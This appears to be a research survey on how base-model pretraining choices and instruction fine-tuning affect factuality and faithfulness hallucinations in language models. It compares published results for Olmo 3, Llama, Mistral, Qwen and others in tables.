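# How pretraining choices affect hallucination after instruction fine-tuning

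## Base models, instruction fine-tuning and two kinds of hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to answer requests. Like all language models, they sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or misreport a document the user has supplied. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. The further training can make hallucinations more or less frequent, and the effect differs from model to model. Some of the difference may come from the data used for this further training, and some from the starting model's training text, how often each fact appeared in it, how long the training ran and how large the network was.

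### From text prediction to chat model

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. Developers start from random weights and adjust them to raise the probability of each next token in a huge body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximizing the sum of log P(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is all the tokens before it. This objective does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. The weights store a fact to the extent that doing so helps predict the text. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter run with the same objective on more selected text. The result is a base model. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because web pages do both.

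Instruction fine-tuning, the usual form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the base model on pairs of instructions and desired answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stick to What You Know* that each pair therefore teaches the model both how to answer and any facts the answer contains.

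Preference optimization usually follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes next, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

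Developers of a few open models have published how much text each training stage used. In the table, the Olmo 3 figures come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), except for the post-training totals, which come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). All the SmolLM3 figures also come from that second paper. The figures for two K2-Horizon models come from *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026).

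| Model | Pretraining tokens | Mid-training tokens | Tokens after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 150–200 billion | 45 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 22 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 250 billion (SFT only) |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (SFT only) |

In all four, the last column is roughly 0.3% to 2% of the text that came before. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo 3 used 2,152,112 prompts for SFT and 259,922 for preference optimization. Research experiments are often far smaller. For example, Becker and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,468 examples from OASST1, a public set of crowd-written conversations.

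Developers can change the order of the stages. Olmo 3 and the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) went through SFT, then DPO, then RL. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers used RL to train five specialist copies of the mid-trained model, merged their weights, and did SFT last. The distinction between base and tuned models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in mid-training, and the K2 Team added transcripts of AI agents in chat format. A recent "untuned" base model may therefore already have had substantial training in following instructions.

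Training stages after SFT can change hallucination rates substantially. Becker and colleagues asked successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for short biographies of 500 people. The share of claims supported by Wikipedia was 30.7% after SFT, 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RL. The number of people the model declined to write about rose from 9 after SFT to 229 after RL. Comparing a finished chat model with its base model therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages, and cannot isolate the effect of instruction fine-tuning.

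### False of the world, or false to the text

The word "hallucination" has several meanings, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define it as a confident wrong answer. For this report, the most useful way to divide hallucinations is one that surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treat as standard.

A factuality hallucination is a generated claim that is factually false. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that names Charles Lindbergh as the first person to walk on the moon. A faithfulness hallucination is a generated claim that contradicts the text the model was given, or that the text does not support. If an article reports that a factory will close in March and the model's summary gives the month as May, the summary is unfaithful even if the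 factory does close in May.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the difference for answers checked against a reference text. An answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. It is factually wrong if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific, checkable claim that is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore unfaithful but not wrong. An answer can also be faithful but wrong. NQ-Swap, one of the tests that Hong and colleagues use, replaces the correct answer in a passage with a random name of the same type, and a model passes only by repeating the false name.

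A model can improve on one kind of hallucination and get worse on the other. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found this in *The FACTS Leaderboard* when they tested two generations of Google's Gemini. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on questions answered from memory rose from 63.2% to 76.4%, while accuracy at keeping to a supplied document fell from 74.2% to 69.0%. The two models may differ in many ways, so the result does not show that fine-tuning caused these opposite changes.

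In a controlled experiment, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026, *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of five sizes on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by eight short documents, and varied how many of the documents were relevant. Training the smallest model on health questions with eight relevant documents raised its accuracy with a helpful document from 75.9% to 83.7%, but lowered its accuracy without any document from 20.6% to 16.3%. Averaged over four subjects, models trained with relevant documents did 1.7 to 6.3 points worse without documents than models trained with irrelevant ones, and the difference was statistically significant at every size but one. They argue that when the answer is in the documents, training can succeed by teaching the model to look it up, with less pressure to store anything in the weights. Because the models picked from a list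 of options rather than writing free text, these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Other instruction data may have the opposite effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that requests that depend on text supplied by the user were rare in three instruction datasets, and proposed that models tuned on such data learn to give that text less weight.

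It is less clear whether faithfulness and factuality inherently conflict. *One SPACE to Rule Them All* (2025) argues that they do, because training for each one develops a separate pattern of internal activity, but the analysis behind this claim used only one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Scores published by Hong and colleagues suggest that a trade-off is common but can be avoided through the choice of data. The official instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B scored 4.6 points higher than its base on faithfulness but 4.7 points lower on factuality. OpenHermes-2.5, which other developers fine-tuned from the same base, improved on both.

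### How researchers measure each kind

Closed-book questions are the simplest test of factuality. The model gets a question without a document, and a person or program compares its reply with a stored answer. Cheng and colleagues built a set of 2,104 questions, each about a single fact that appears in Wikipedia, keeping only questions that were difficult for a group of open models. A model can also decline to answer, which complicates the scoring. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two models matched the reference descriptions equally often, at 38.8%, but one hallucinated in 30% of its replies and the other in nearly 59%, mainly because the first declined more often.

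Long answers can mix true and false statements, so researchers split each answer into small claims and check them separately. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" becomes one claim about a place and another about a year. A program retrieves evidence for each claim, and a second model judges whether the evidence supports it. The supported-claim share is the percentage of claims judged to be supported. Becker and colleagues apply this method to the 500 biographies, using the person's Wikipedia page as evidence, and to WildHalu, a set of 500 people, places, products and other things that real users asked about, using evidence from Google Search. The share depends heavily on the test. The same fine-tuned model scored 76.6% on WildHalu and 36.0% on the biographies, where many of the subjects are obscure.

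Summary checking tests faithfulness. A judge, usually another language model, looks for statements in the summary that the source document does not support, and no other evidence is allowed. Hong and colleagues used an older method, ROUGE-L, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a summary written by a person. ROUGE-L is easy to compute, but a summary with "not" in the wrong place can still score well. Reading tests can also measure faithfulness. Some include questions that the passage cannot answer, and a faithful model has to recognize that.

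### Level, change and interaction

"Does the base model matter for hallucination?" can mean at least three things: how much a tuned model hallucinates, how much the tuning changed that, or whether the change depends on the base model. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

Write H(b,d) for the hallucination rate of base model b after instruction fine-tuning on data d, measured on a fixed test, and H(b,0) for the rate of the same base without fine-tuning. The level is H(b,d) itself. The change is

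H(b,d) − H(b,0).

For two bases and two datasets, the interaction is

[H(b1,d1) − H(b1,d2)] − [H(b2,d1) − H(b2,d2)].

Each bracket is the effect of using dataset d1 instead of d2 on one base model. If this effect is the same for both base models, the interaction is zero.

Invented numbers make this concrete. All of them are percentages of answers that contain a hallucination.

| | Untuned | Tuned on d1 | Tuned on d2 | Change from d1 | Change from d2 |
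|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, base b1 | 20 | 30 | 25 | +10 | +5 |
| Case A, base b2 | 40 | 50 | 45 | +10 | +5 |
| Case B, base b1 | 20 | 30 | 25 | +10 | +5 |
| Case B, base b2 | 40 | 60 | 45 | +20 | +5 |

In case A, a model built on b2 hallucinates 20 points more than one built on b1, whichever dataset is used. Fine-tuning on a given dataset adds the same amount to both, so the interaction is (30 − 25) − (50 − 45) = 0, and a developer could compare d1 with d2 on either base and get the same answer. In case B, d1 does twice as much damage to b2 as to b1, and the interaction is (30 − 25) − (60 − 45) = −10. A developer who had tested d1 only on b1 would badly underestimate its effect on b2.

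The untuned rates cancel out of the interaction formula. This is convenient because an untuned base often ignores instructions, and its score depends heavily on how the researcher words the prompt. But suppose fine-tuning on d1 raised b2's rate from 40 to 60, and fine-tuning on d2 raised it from 40 to 55. The interaction would be (30 − 25) − (60 − 55) = 0, even though both datasets harmed b2 more than b1. To catch this, a study has to measure the untuned bases as well and treat "no fine-tuning" as one of the datasets.

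Published results often fill only part of such a table. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B on the same OASST1 examples and got nearly equal shares of supported claims, 76.6% and 77.9% on WildHalu and 36.0% and 37.3% on biographies. The main results don't include scores for the untuned bases, so fine-tuning could still have changed the two models' shares quite differently. Each base was also fine-tuned on a second, larger dataset, but Qwen's was Tülu 3 and Olmo's was Dolci, so the interaction between base model and dataset can't be worked out either.

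Even with a full table of results, the comparison between base models depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 11.0% to 15.0%, and that of Qwen2-7B from 2.0% to 2.4%. The rise was ten times as large for Llama in percentage points, but the relative increases were 36% and 20%. DPO is preference optimization, but the same arithmetic applies to instruction fine-tuning. A base model that rarely hallucinates has little room to improve, and that alone can make the effect of fine-tuning, measured in percentage points, differ between base models.

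Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because each one combines the sampling errors of four rates. If each rate in case B is based on 500 independent answers, the standard error of the interaction is about 4 points, so even a 10-point effect would be only about 2.5 standard errors from zero.

### What "a different base" can mean

Several pretraining choices might produce such differences. Developers choose which sources to include in the corpus and in what proportions. They can also influence how often each fact recurs and in how many wordings. For example, Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicate documents from a collection of trillions of tokens, then repeated the documents they rated most highly. About 10 trillion of *K2-Horizon*'s pretraining tokens are synthetic, including rewritten versions of existing text.

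Length of training is a separate choice, since developers can stop early or late on the same corpus. Models in the K2-Horizon family were trained on 5 trillion to 22 trillion tokens and have from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Some are dense, meaning that they use every weight for every prediction, and others are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. A dense model with 32 billion parameters and a mixture of experts with 36 billion were trained on the same data, which makes them an especially clean pair for comparing architectures.

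The context window used in pretraining, which is the stretch of text a model can draw on at once, may also matter. Uzunoglu and colleagues pretrained small models on 10 billion tokens of books and changed only the context window. At all four model sizes, accuracy on closed-book multiple-choice questions peaked at a window of about 2,000 tokens and declined with longer windows.

Two base models from different developers usually differ in most of these respects at once. Qwen 3 4B and Olmo 3 7B differ in size and corpus, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that Olmo 3 trained on about a sixth as many tokens as comparable Qwen 3 models. If the two responded differently to the same instruction data, we would know that the choice of base model matters, but not which difference between them was responsible.

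## Released base models compared with their instruction-tuned versions

Developers of open models often publish both a base model and the instruction-tuned version they made from it. Researchers can give the two the same test and subtract one score from the other, without training anything themselves. For a base b1 and its developer's post-training d1, this gives the change H(b1,d1) − H(b1,0). Comparing two such pairs is harder, because the second developer used different data as well as a different base:

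[H(b1,d1) − H(b1,0)] − [H(b2,d2) − H(b2,0)].

When two released pairs differ, the cause could be the base models, the post-training, or how well each suits the other, and comparing the pairs can't show which. A change that recurs across many pairs probably has something to do with instruction tuning in general. Bases that several teams have fine-tuned are more informative, since pretraining can't explain differences among their tuned versions.

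### Family resemblance on the Hallucinations Leaderboard

In an early comparison of base and tuned models in 2024, Hong and colleagues tested 20 open models of up to 13 billion parameters on 15 tasks and averaged the results into a faithfulness score and a factuality score. They also used a clustering algorithm to group models with similar results across the tasks. Models from the same family, such as Llama-2, GPT-Neo or Bloom, tended to fall into the same cluster, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Hong and colleagues concluded that a model's tendency to hallucinate depends more on its family than on whether it is a base or a tuned model, and suggested that shared architecture and pretraining data were the reason.

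Their own scores for base and tuned models allow a check. Changes from the base are in brackets.

| Model | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B (base)** | 37.9 | 40.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.7 (+0.8) | 42.5 (+2.4) |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 37.1 (−0.8) | 51.4 (+11.3) |
| **Llama-2-13B (base)** | 39.8 | 44.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 42.3 (+2.6) | 44.6 (+0.1) |
| **Mistral-7B (base)** | 38.6 | 55.4 |
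| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43.3 (+4.6) | 50.7 (−4.7) |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 36.1 (−2.5) | 55.1 (−0.3) |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 43.9 (+5.3) | 57.4 (+2.0) |
| **Falcon-7B (base)** | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 33.6 (+0.8) | 38.9 (−2.8) |

Faithfulness scores span 5.8 points across the three 7-billion-parameter base models and 7.7 points across the three tuned versions of Mistral-7B. Factuality scores span 15.3 points across the base models, compared with 6.7 across the tuned Mistral models and 8.9 between the two tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. The choice of base model therefore affects factuality more than tuning does, but it doesn't determine how the tuned models rank. Vicuna scored slightly higher on factuality than Mistral-7B-Instruct, although its base model scored 15 points lower than Mistral-7B.

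The family matters even less for the change in factuality. The official tuned versions of the three small bases changed by +2.4, −4.7 and −2.8 points, a range of 7.1. This range is about the same as the one within Mistral-7B and smaller than the one within Llama-2-7B. The clustering result is compatible with these results because it concerns levels rather than changes. Two models that learned the same facts in pretraining can have similar profiles across tasks even if fine-tuning helped one and harmed the other.

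Hong and colleagues also concluded that tuned models are more faithful than their base models. This holds for five of the seven tuned models in the table, including all the official ones. The exceptions are Vicuna and Zephyr, and Zephyr's developers used DPO as well as instruction fine-tuning. Part of the gain may not reflect less hallucination, because the faithfulness score includes IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions rather than whether it reports documents accurately.

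### Attention and recurrence

A base model's architecture might affect what fine-tuning does. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at every earlier token. Recurrent models instead compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which they update with each token. Hybrid models use both methods. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues ran the Leaderboard's tasks on all three types in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (2024).

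Twelve of the 13 attention-only models became more faithful after tuning, by up to 13.0 points, while Falcon-7B lost 0.7 points. All four recurrent and hybrid models became less faithful, though three of them lost less than 0.3 points. Changes in factuality had no such pattern, ranging from −6.0 to +4.2 points for attention-only models and from −0.9 to +3.3 for recurrent and hybrid models.

The proposed explanation is that recurrent models already rely heavily on the text in the prompt, so instruction tuning has less to add. The untuned models' scores give this some support. On a test that asks for an unusual ending to a well-known proverb, the recurrent FalconMamba-7B scored 58.8 and the attention-based Falcon-7B scored 38.9. Falcon scored higher on questions about obscure facts, with 17.5 to FalconMamba's 0.7.

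Much of the faithfulness gap again comes from instruction-following tests. Tuning raised Llama-3-8B's score by 26.8 points on these tests and by 3.6 on reading comprehension, but lowered its summarization score by 1.6. Before tuning, FalconMamba scored about 21 points higher than Llama-3-8B on instruction following, so it had less room to improve.

Released models of different architectures also differ in their training data, so Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues built a controlled comparison. They replaced a quarter or half of Llama-3-8B's attention layers with layers from Mamba, a recurrent architecture. In a second set of models, they kept attention but reset the same number of layers to fresh weights. They retrained the new layers on the same text, then fine-tuned every model on the same instructions.

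| Share of layers changed | Type of new layer | Faithfulness before tuning | Faithfulness after tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Attention | 31.4 | 35.7 | +4.3 |
| 25% | Mamba | 35.7 | 35.9 | +0.2 |
| 50% | Attention | 30.3 | 34.8 | +4.5 |
| 50% | Mamba | 34.3 | 34.5 | +0.1 |

The changes in faithfulness differ as predicted, and the instruction data cannot explain the difference here. But the attention models gained more because they started lower, and the final scores are almost the same. Architecture therefore affected the size of the change far more than the final faithfulness. The test is also fairly artificial, since the retrained layers had seen much less text than the rest of the network.

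The two studies have conflicting results for some of the same model families. Official tuning lowered Mistral-7B's factuality by 4.7 points in the 2024 Leaderboard results but raised it by 4.2 in the architecture study. This discrepancy is probably due to differences in model version, prompt or scoring. The change between one base model and its tuned version is therefore weak evidence, even when the tasks have the same names.

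### Using, declining and believing supplied text

Faithfulness matters most in practice when a model answers from documents retrieved by a search system. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, compared four base models with their tuned versions on this task. They gave each model a question and one to ten Wikipedia passages, and told it to extract the answer or reply "NO-RES" if the passages didn't contain it. They checked whether the correct answer appeared in the reply.

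The base models did better than their instruction-tuned versions, by 20% on average. The table shows each base model's lead in percentage points, averaged over the different numbers of passages. These figures are from runs where neither model used a chat template (the formatting that marks the user's and assistant's turns).

| Family | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +9.2 | +17.9 |
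| Llama 3 8B | +10.9 | +37.5 |
| Falcon 7B | +1.9 | +7.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 | +5.8 |

Mistral was a partial exception, but not when the researchers also asked for a quotation as proof. Its base model then led by 3.4 points on Natural Questions. Llama 3's tuned model trailed its base model by a very large margin on TriviaQA, mostly because of formatting. Without its chat template, the tuned model produced random text when it had few passages. With ten passages, it trailed by only 6.4 points. With the template, the models gave long replies, which was a problem because the researchers had capped replies at as few as 15 tokens.

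Accuracy also counts some unfaithful answers as correct. The base models often gave the right answer when no passage contained it, evidently from parametric knowledge, although they were instructed to reply "NO-RES". Llama 2's base model seldom declined, while its tuned version declined 30% of the time when it had one passage and the answer was missing, which is still poor but much better. Cuconasu and colleagues removed the instruction to decline and found that the base models remained more accurate, so obedience to that instruction doesn't explain the whole gap. Their results suggest that these tuned models were worse at producing the right answer but better at recognizing that the documents lacked it.

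A model that trusts supplied text may also repeat its errors. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, first found the multiple-choice questions that each model could answer from memory. They then added a persuasive paragraph in favour of a wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it. The paragraph appeared either in a user's turn or in an earlier turn by the assistant. These are the percentages of switched answers for questions from Natural Questions:

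| Model | From user: base | From user: tuned | From assistant: base | From assistant: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3 | 77.3 | 66.4 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7 | 92.4 | 65.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 54.6 | 84.3 | 62.4 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6 | 84.6 | 78.7 | 86.0 |

All four base models were more likely to accept misinformation from the assistant than from the user. After tuning, all except Qwen2.5-7B were more likely to accept it from the user. Han and colleagues suggest architecture, pretraining data or instruction tuning as possible reasons, but say they can't determine the cause because the developers haven't disclosed enough about the tuning.

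Qwen may be less of an outlier than its ranking suggests. Its susceptibility to user-supplied misinformation rose by 16 points after tuning, and the other models' susceptibility also rose. The user's influence relative to the assistant's grew by similar amounts in Qwen (8.7 points) and Mistral (9.2), but Mistral had started closer to the point where the two are equal. In the tuned Qwen, the remaining gap between them is 1.4 points, or about four questions. The gap was larger, at 7.2 points, on questions from another test, TruthfulQA.

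The two Llama models differ much more. Tuning made Llama-3-8B less likely to accept false information from the assistant and Llama-3.1-8B more likely to, by about 20 points each, so even closely related releases from one developer can respond to tuning in opposite ways. Tuning did make all four models more susceptible to false information from the user, on all three sets of questions in the main experiment. Many of these errors are faithful to the source, because the prompt instructed the models to answer from a document that was false.

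### Factual recall and confidence

Two studies published in 2026, covering Gemma 3 and Qwen3 as well as older models, give more consistent evidence that instruction tuning reduces factual recall. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested four base models and their tuned versions on the areas of 100 places such as lakes, accepting any number within 5% of the true value. They gave both versions the same unfinished sentences to complete, and also tested the tuned versions through their chat interfaces.

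| Model | Base | Tuned, same prompt | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The base versions also did at least as well on the seating capacities of venues. In the full system that Khalil and Mourad entered in a competition, replacing the tuned Gemma 3 27B with its base raised the overall score from 0.568 to 0.684. The gain was 0.203 on questions about areas but only 0.012 on questions about which countries share a border, which both versions answered well.

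The size of the loss clearly varies. Assuming the scores are independent, the 0.29 gap between the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 27B is about five standard errors from zero, while the 0.08 gap for Gemma 2 27B is just over one. Khalil and Mourad infer that the loss depends on the particular tuning run. That is plausible, but the two Gemma generations also have different base models, and the one that lost more had more knowledge before tuning, so pretraining could explain their data just as well.

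They also propose that the tuned Gemma 3 models forgot facts. When they sampled repeated answers, the 27B base model gave the correct area at least once for 95% of places, compared with 69% for its tuned version. But tuning can make a model unlikely to produce a fact that its weights still store, so the fact may not appear in a handful of samples.

That possibility fits what Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found about confidence. They put about 22,000 trivia questions to five pairs of models and recorded the average probability each model assigned to the tokens of its answer. They called a wrong answer a confident error if this average was at least 0.95.

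| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: tuned | Confident errors: base | Confident errors: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 104 | 2,061 |

Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points after instruction tuning in every pair. Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, but these ratios exaggerate the differences between families because the starting counts were small. For example, the ratio is higher for Llama-3.1-8B than for Mistral-7B, although tuning added 558 confident errors to Llama and 1,269 to Mistral. The tuned models also became confident about more of their correct answers, but a quarter of Mistral-7B-Instruct's confident answers were wrong, compared with 4% for its base model.

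Huang, Li and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error. The tuned models repeated the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. A model that repeats itself this often will show less variety in a small sample, whether or not it has lost the underlying fact.

To separate the effect of the weights from that of the chat template, the researchers also gave three tuned models the plain prompts they had used for the base models. Confident errors were still 13.7 times as common as in the base model for Mistral-7B, 6.0 times for Llama-3-8B and 4.1 times for Qwen3-8B. Of the confident errors that tuning and the template had added together, about half remained without the template for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for Llama. The weights clearly matter, but these counts don't support the researchers' conclusion that they account for most of the increase.

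Instruction tuning doesn't always reduce a model's knowledge. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) asked models about the make-up of the US population, such as how common diabetes is in different age groups. They compared base and tuned versions of models including Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, and found no substantial difference overall, with tuning helping in some cases and hurting in others. However, the best tuned models averaged only 22 out of 100 on the simpler questions, where zero is no better than a uniform guess, so the base models may have had little knowledge to lose.

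### Olmo 3 after each stage

Most released pairs include only the models from before and after post-training. For Olmo 3 7B, Becker and colleagues' WildHalu results help interpret the rise on biographies described earlier.

| Stage | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals (of 500) | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 30.7% | 9 | 77.9% | 7 |
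| After DPO | 45.7% | 200 | 76.6% | 25 |
| After RL | 51.8% | 229 | 78.5% | 29 |

The improvement on biographies is large, and nearly all the extra refusals came with DPO. The model wrote roughly 10,500 unsupported claims after SFT and 4,500 after RL, which benefits users. But this could have happened without the model learning anything about the people. If the SFT model had refused to write about the 229 people it knew least about and kept its other answers unchanged, the share of its claims that were supported would have risen to about 56%, assuming almost all its supported claims were about the other people. On WildHalu, the model rarely refused and the share barely changed, which also suggests that the main change was in when the model answered.

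Later training stages don't repair every weakness. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tracks how well Olmo 3 judges the sources it reads. Between the end of SFT and the last round of RL, the model's score for telling coherent research methods from incoherent ones rose from 0.44 to 0.61, but its score for spotting fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. Neither these results nor the biography results include a score for the base model, so they don't show whether such weaknesses come from pretraining or from the instruction data.

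The biography test also shows that comparing finished models can be a misleading way to judge their bases. The official Qwen 3 4B Instruct had 60.5% of its claims supported, 8.7 points more than the final Olmo 3 7B. But when Becker and colleagues fine-tuned both bases on the same OASST1 examples, Olmo scored 1.3 points higher than Qwen.

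## Why results from different studies are hard to compare

Studies of instruction tuning and faithfulness sometimes reach opposite conclusions. *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that training a version of LLaMA-7B on instruction data cut its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers from 0.82 to 0.55, where 1 is the best possible score. Hong and colleagues found that most tuned models on the Hallucinations Leaderboard were more faithful than their base models. Both results can be correct, because the studies used different starting models, tasks, metrics and answer lengths.

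### One large loss and several gains

Wu and colleagues did not start from the plain base model. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on tasks that depend on supplied text: questions with short answers, questions with full-sentence answers, and news summaries. They then trained it on about 257,000 public instruction examples, after removing those that came with a text to read. With c for the text-based data and d for the instruction data, they measured

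H(b, c then d) − H(b, c),

whereas the Leaderboard compares H(b,d) with H(b,0). The same instruction data could raise hallucination in the first case and lower it in the second. A model fresh from training on faithful answers has more to lose, and further training on different data can erode what it has just learned.

Their other experiments fit this explanation. Vicuna-7B, which other developers made from LLaMA-7B using chat conversations, scored only 0.43 for faithfulness on the same tasks. Training Vicuna on the text-based data raised its faithfulness to 0.82 but cut its instruction-following score from 0.79 to 0.49. Training it on a mixture of text-based and instruction data gave 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.75 for instruction following. Instruction data therefore did little harm to faithfulness when it was mixed with text-based data.

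The type of task also matters. The loss was large on tasks where the model writes its own sentences, but relatively small when it only had to copy a phrase from a passage. Only two of the Leaderboard's nine faithfulness tests require a summary. In most of the others, the model gives a short answer, chooses between options or follows an instruction.

Wu and colleagues compared summaries and full-sentence answers with the source using an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The Leaderboard scores summaries by word overlap, using ROUGE-L. Wu and colleagues also computed ROUGE-L, but it fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, so with that metric alone they would have found almost no change. In one of their examples, the model was given instructions for drawing a spider's web and at first summarized two of the steps. After instruction tuning, it called the text "a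 simple and easy to follow tutorial" and a great way to practise drawing, neither of which the source says.

Longer answers could explain part of the loss, since they leave more room for unsupported claims. Answers in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries and 6 for the short answers. Wu and colleagues therefore separately scored outputs no longer than the reference answer and outputs more than 100 tokens longer than it. Faithfulness fell substantially in both groups, but more in the long one. Length is probably not the whole explanation, but this check is imperfect because the short group may contain different documents before and after tuning.

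### Bases and tuning recipes that differ in many ways

Base models from different developers are rarely well matched. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) compares diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over repeated passes, with conventional models, which write from left to right. To address the matching problem, it pairs LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, which has a similar size and architecture, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights were used to initialize Dream.

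On 5,000 factual questions, LLaDA's hallucination rate was 9.2 points higher than Llama's, but Dream's was only 3.5 points higher than Qwen's. Dream started from Qwen's weights, so the smaller gap suggests that differences in stored knowledge contributed to the larger one. The comparison doesn't prove this, because LLaDA and Dream also differ in how they were trained and how they generate text. Guo and Tan point out that Dream and Qwen are not perfectly matched either, because converting a model to diffusion changes its weights.

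Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can distort confidence scores that average the probabilities of an answer's tokens. Once a model has written the first half of a name, the rest is often nearly certain. A tokenizer that splits names into more pieces can therefore produce a higher average for the same answer, even if the answer as a whole is no more probable.

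When a study compares released tuned models, differences between the developers' tuning recipes can also affect the results. Guo and Tan asked base and tuned models about 2,000 invented species and medicines, and counted how often the models described them as real. For Llama-3-8B, the rate rose from 73.4% before tuning to 96.3% after. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 94.1% to 79.6%. The developers' different recipes could explain all of this contrast, even though it looks like a large interaction between base model and tuning.

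Becker and colleagues give the same warning about comparing their own fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B with the official one. Alibaba has not released its data mixture or the checkpoint after SFT, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects of the training stages. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) had already raised this kind of problem, saying that instruction-tuning studies often changed the model and the dataset together.

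The untuned baseline has also changed over time. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how OLMo 2's developers trained it on about 5 trillion tokens of mostly web text, then on a smaller, higher-quality mix that included synthetic data and was chosen to strengthen weak capabilities. In newer models such as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, this second stage also includes instruction-style text, so H(b,0) already reflects some of the changes that instruction tuning would once have made. The same instruction data could therefore change an older base much more than a recent one, even if both tuned models ended up equally reliable. Some models have no baseline available. Plečko and colleagues note that Phi-4's developers withheld its base version because of safety concerns.

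### Prompts that change the ranking

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using prompts with worked examples (few-shot) and without them (zero-shot). The experiment shows how much a prompt can affect a comparison between base and tuned models, although GSM8K does not test hallucination. The table gives the percentage of problems that a model solved at least once in 20 attempts.

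| Model | Zero-shot: base | Zero-shot: tuned | Eight examples: base | Eight examples: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama-3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

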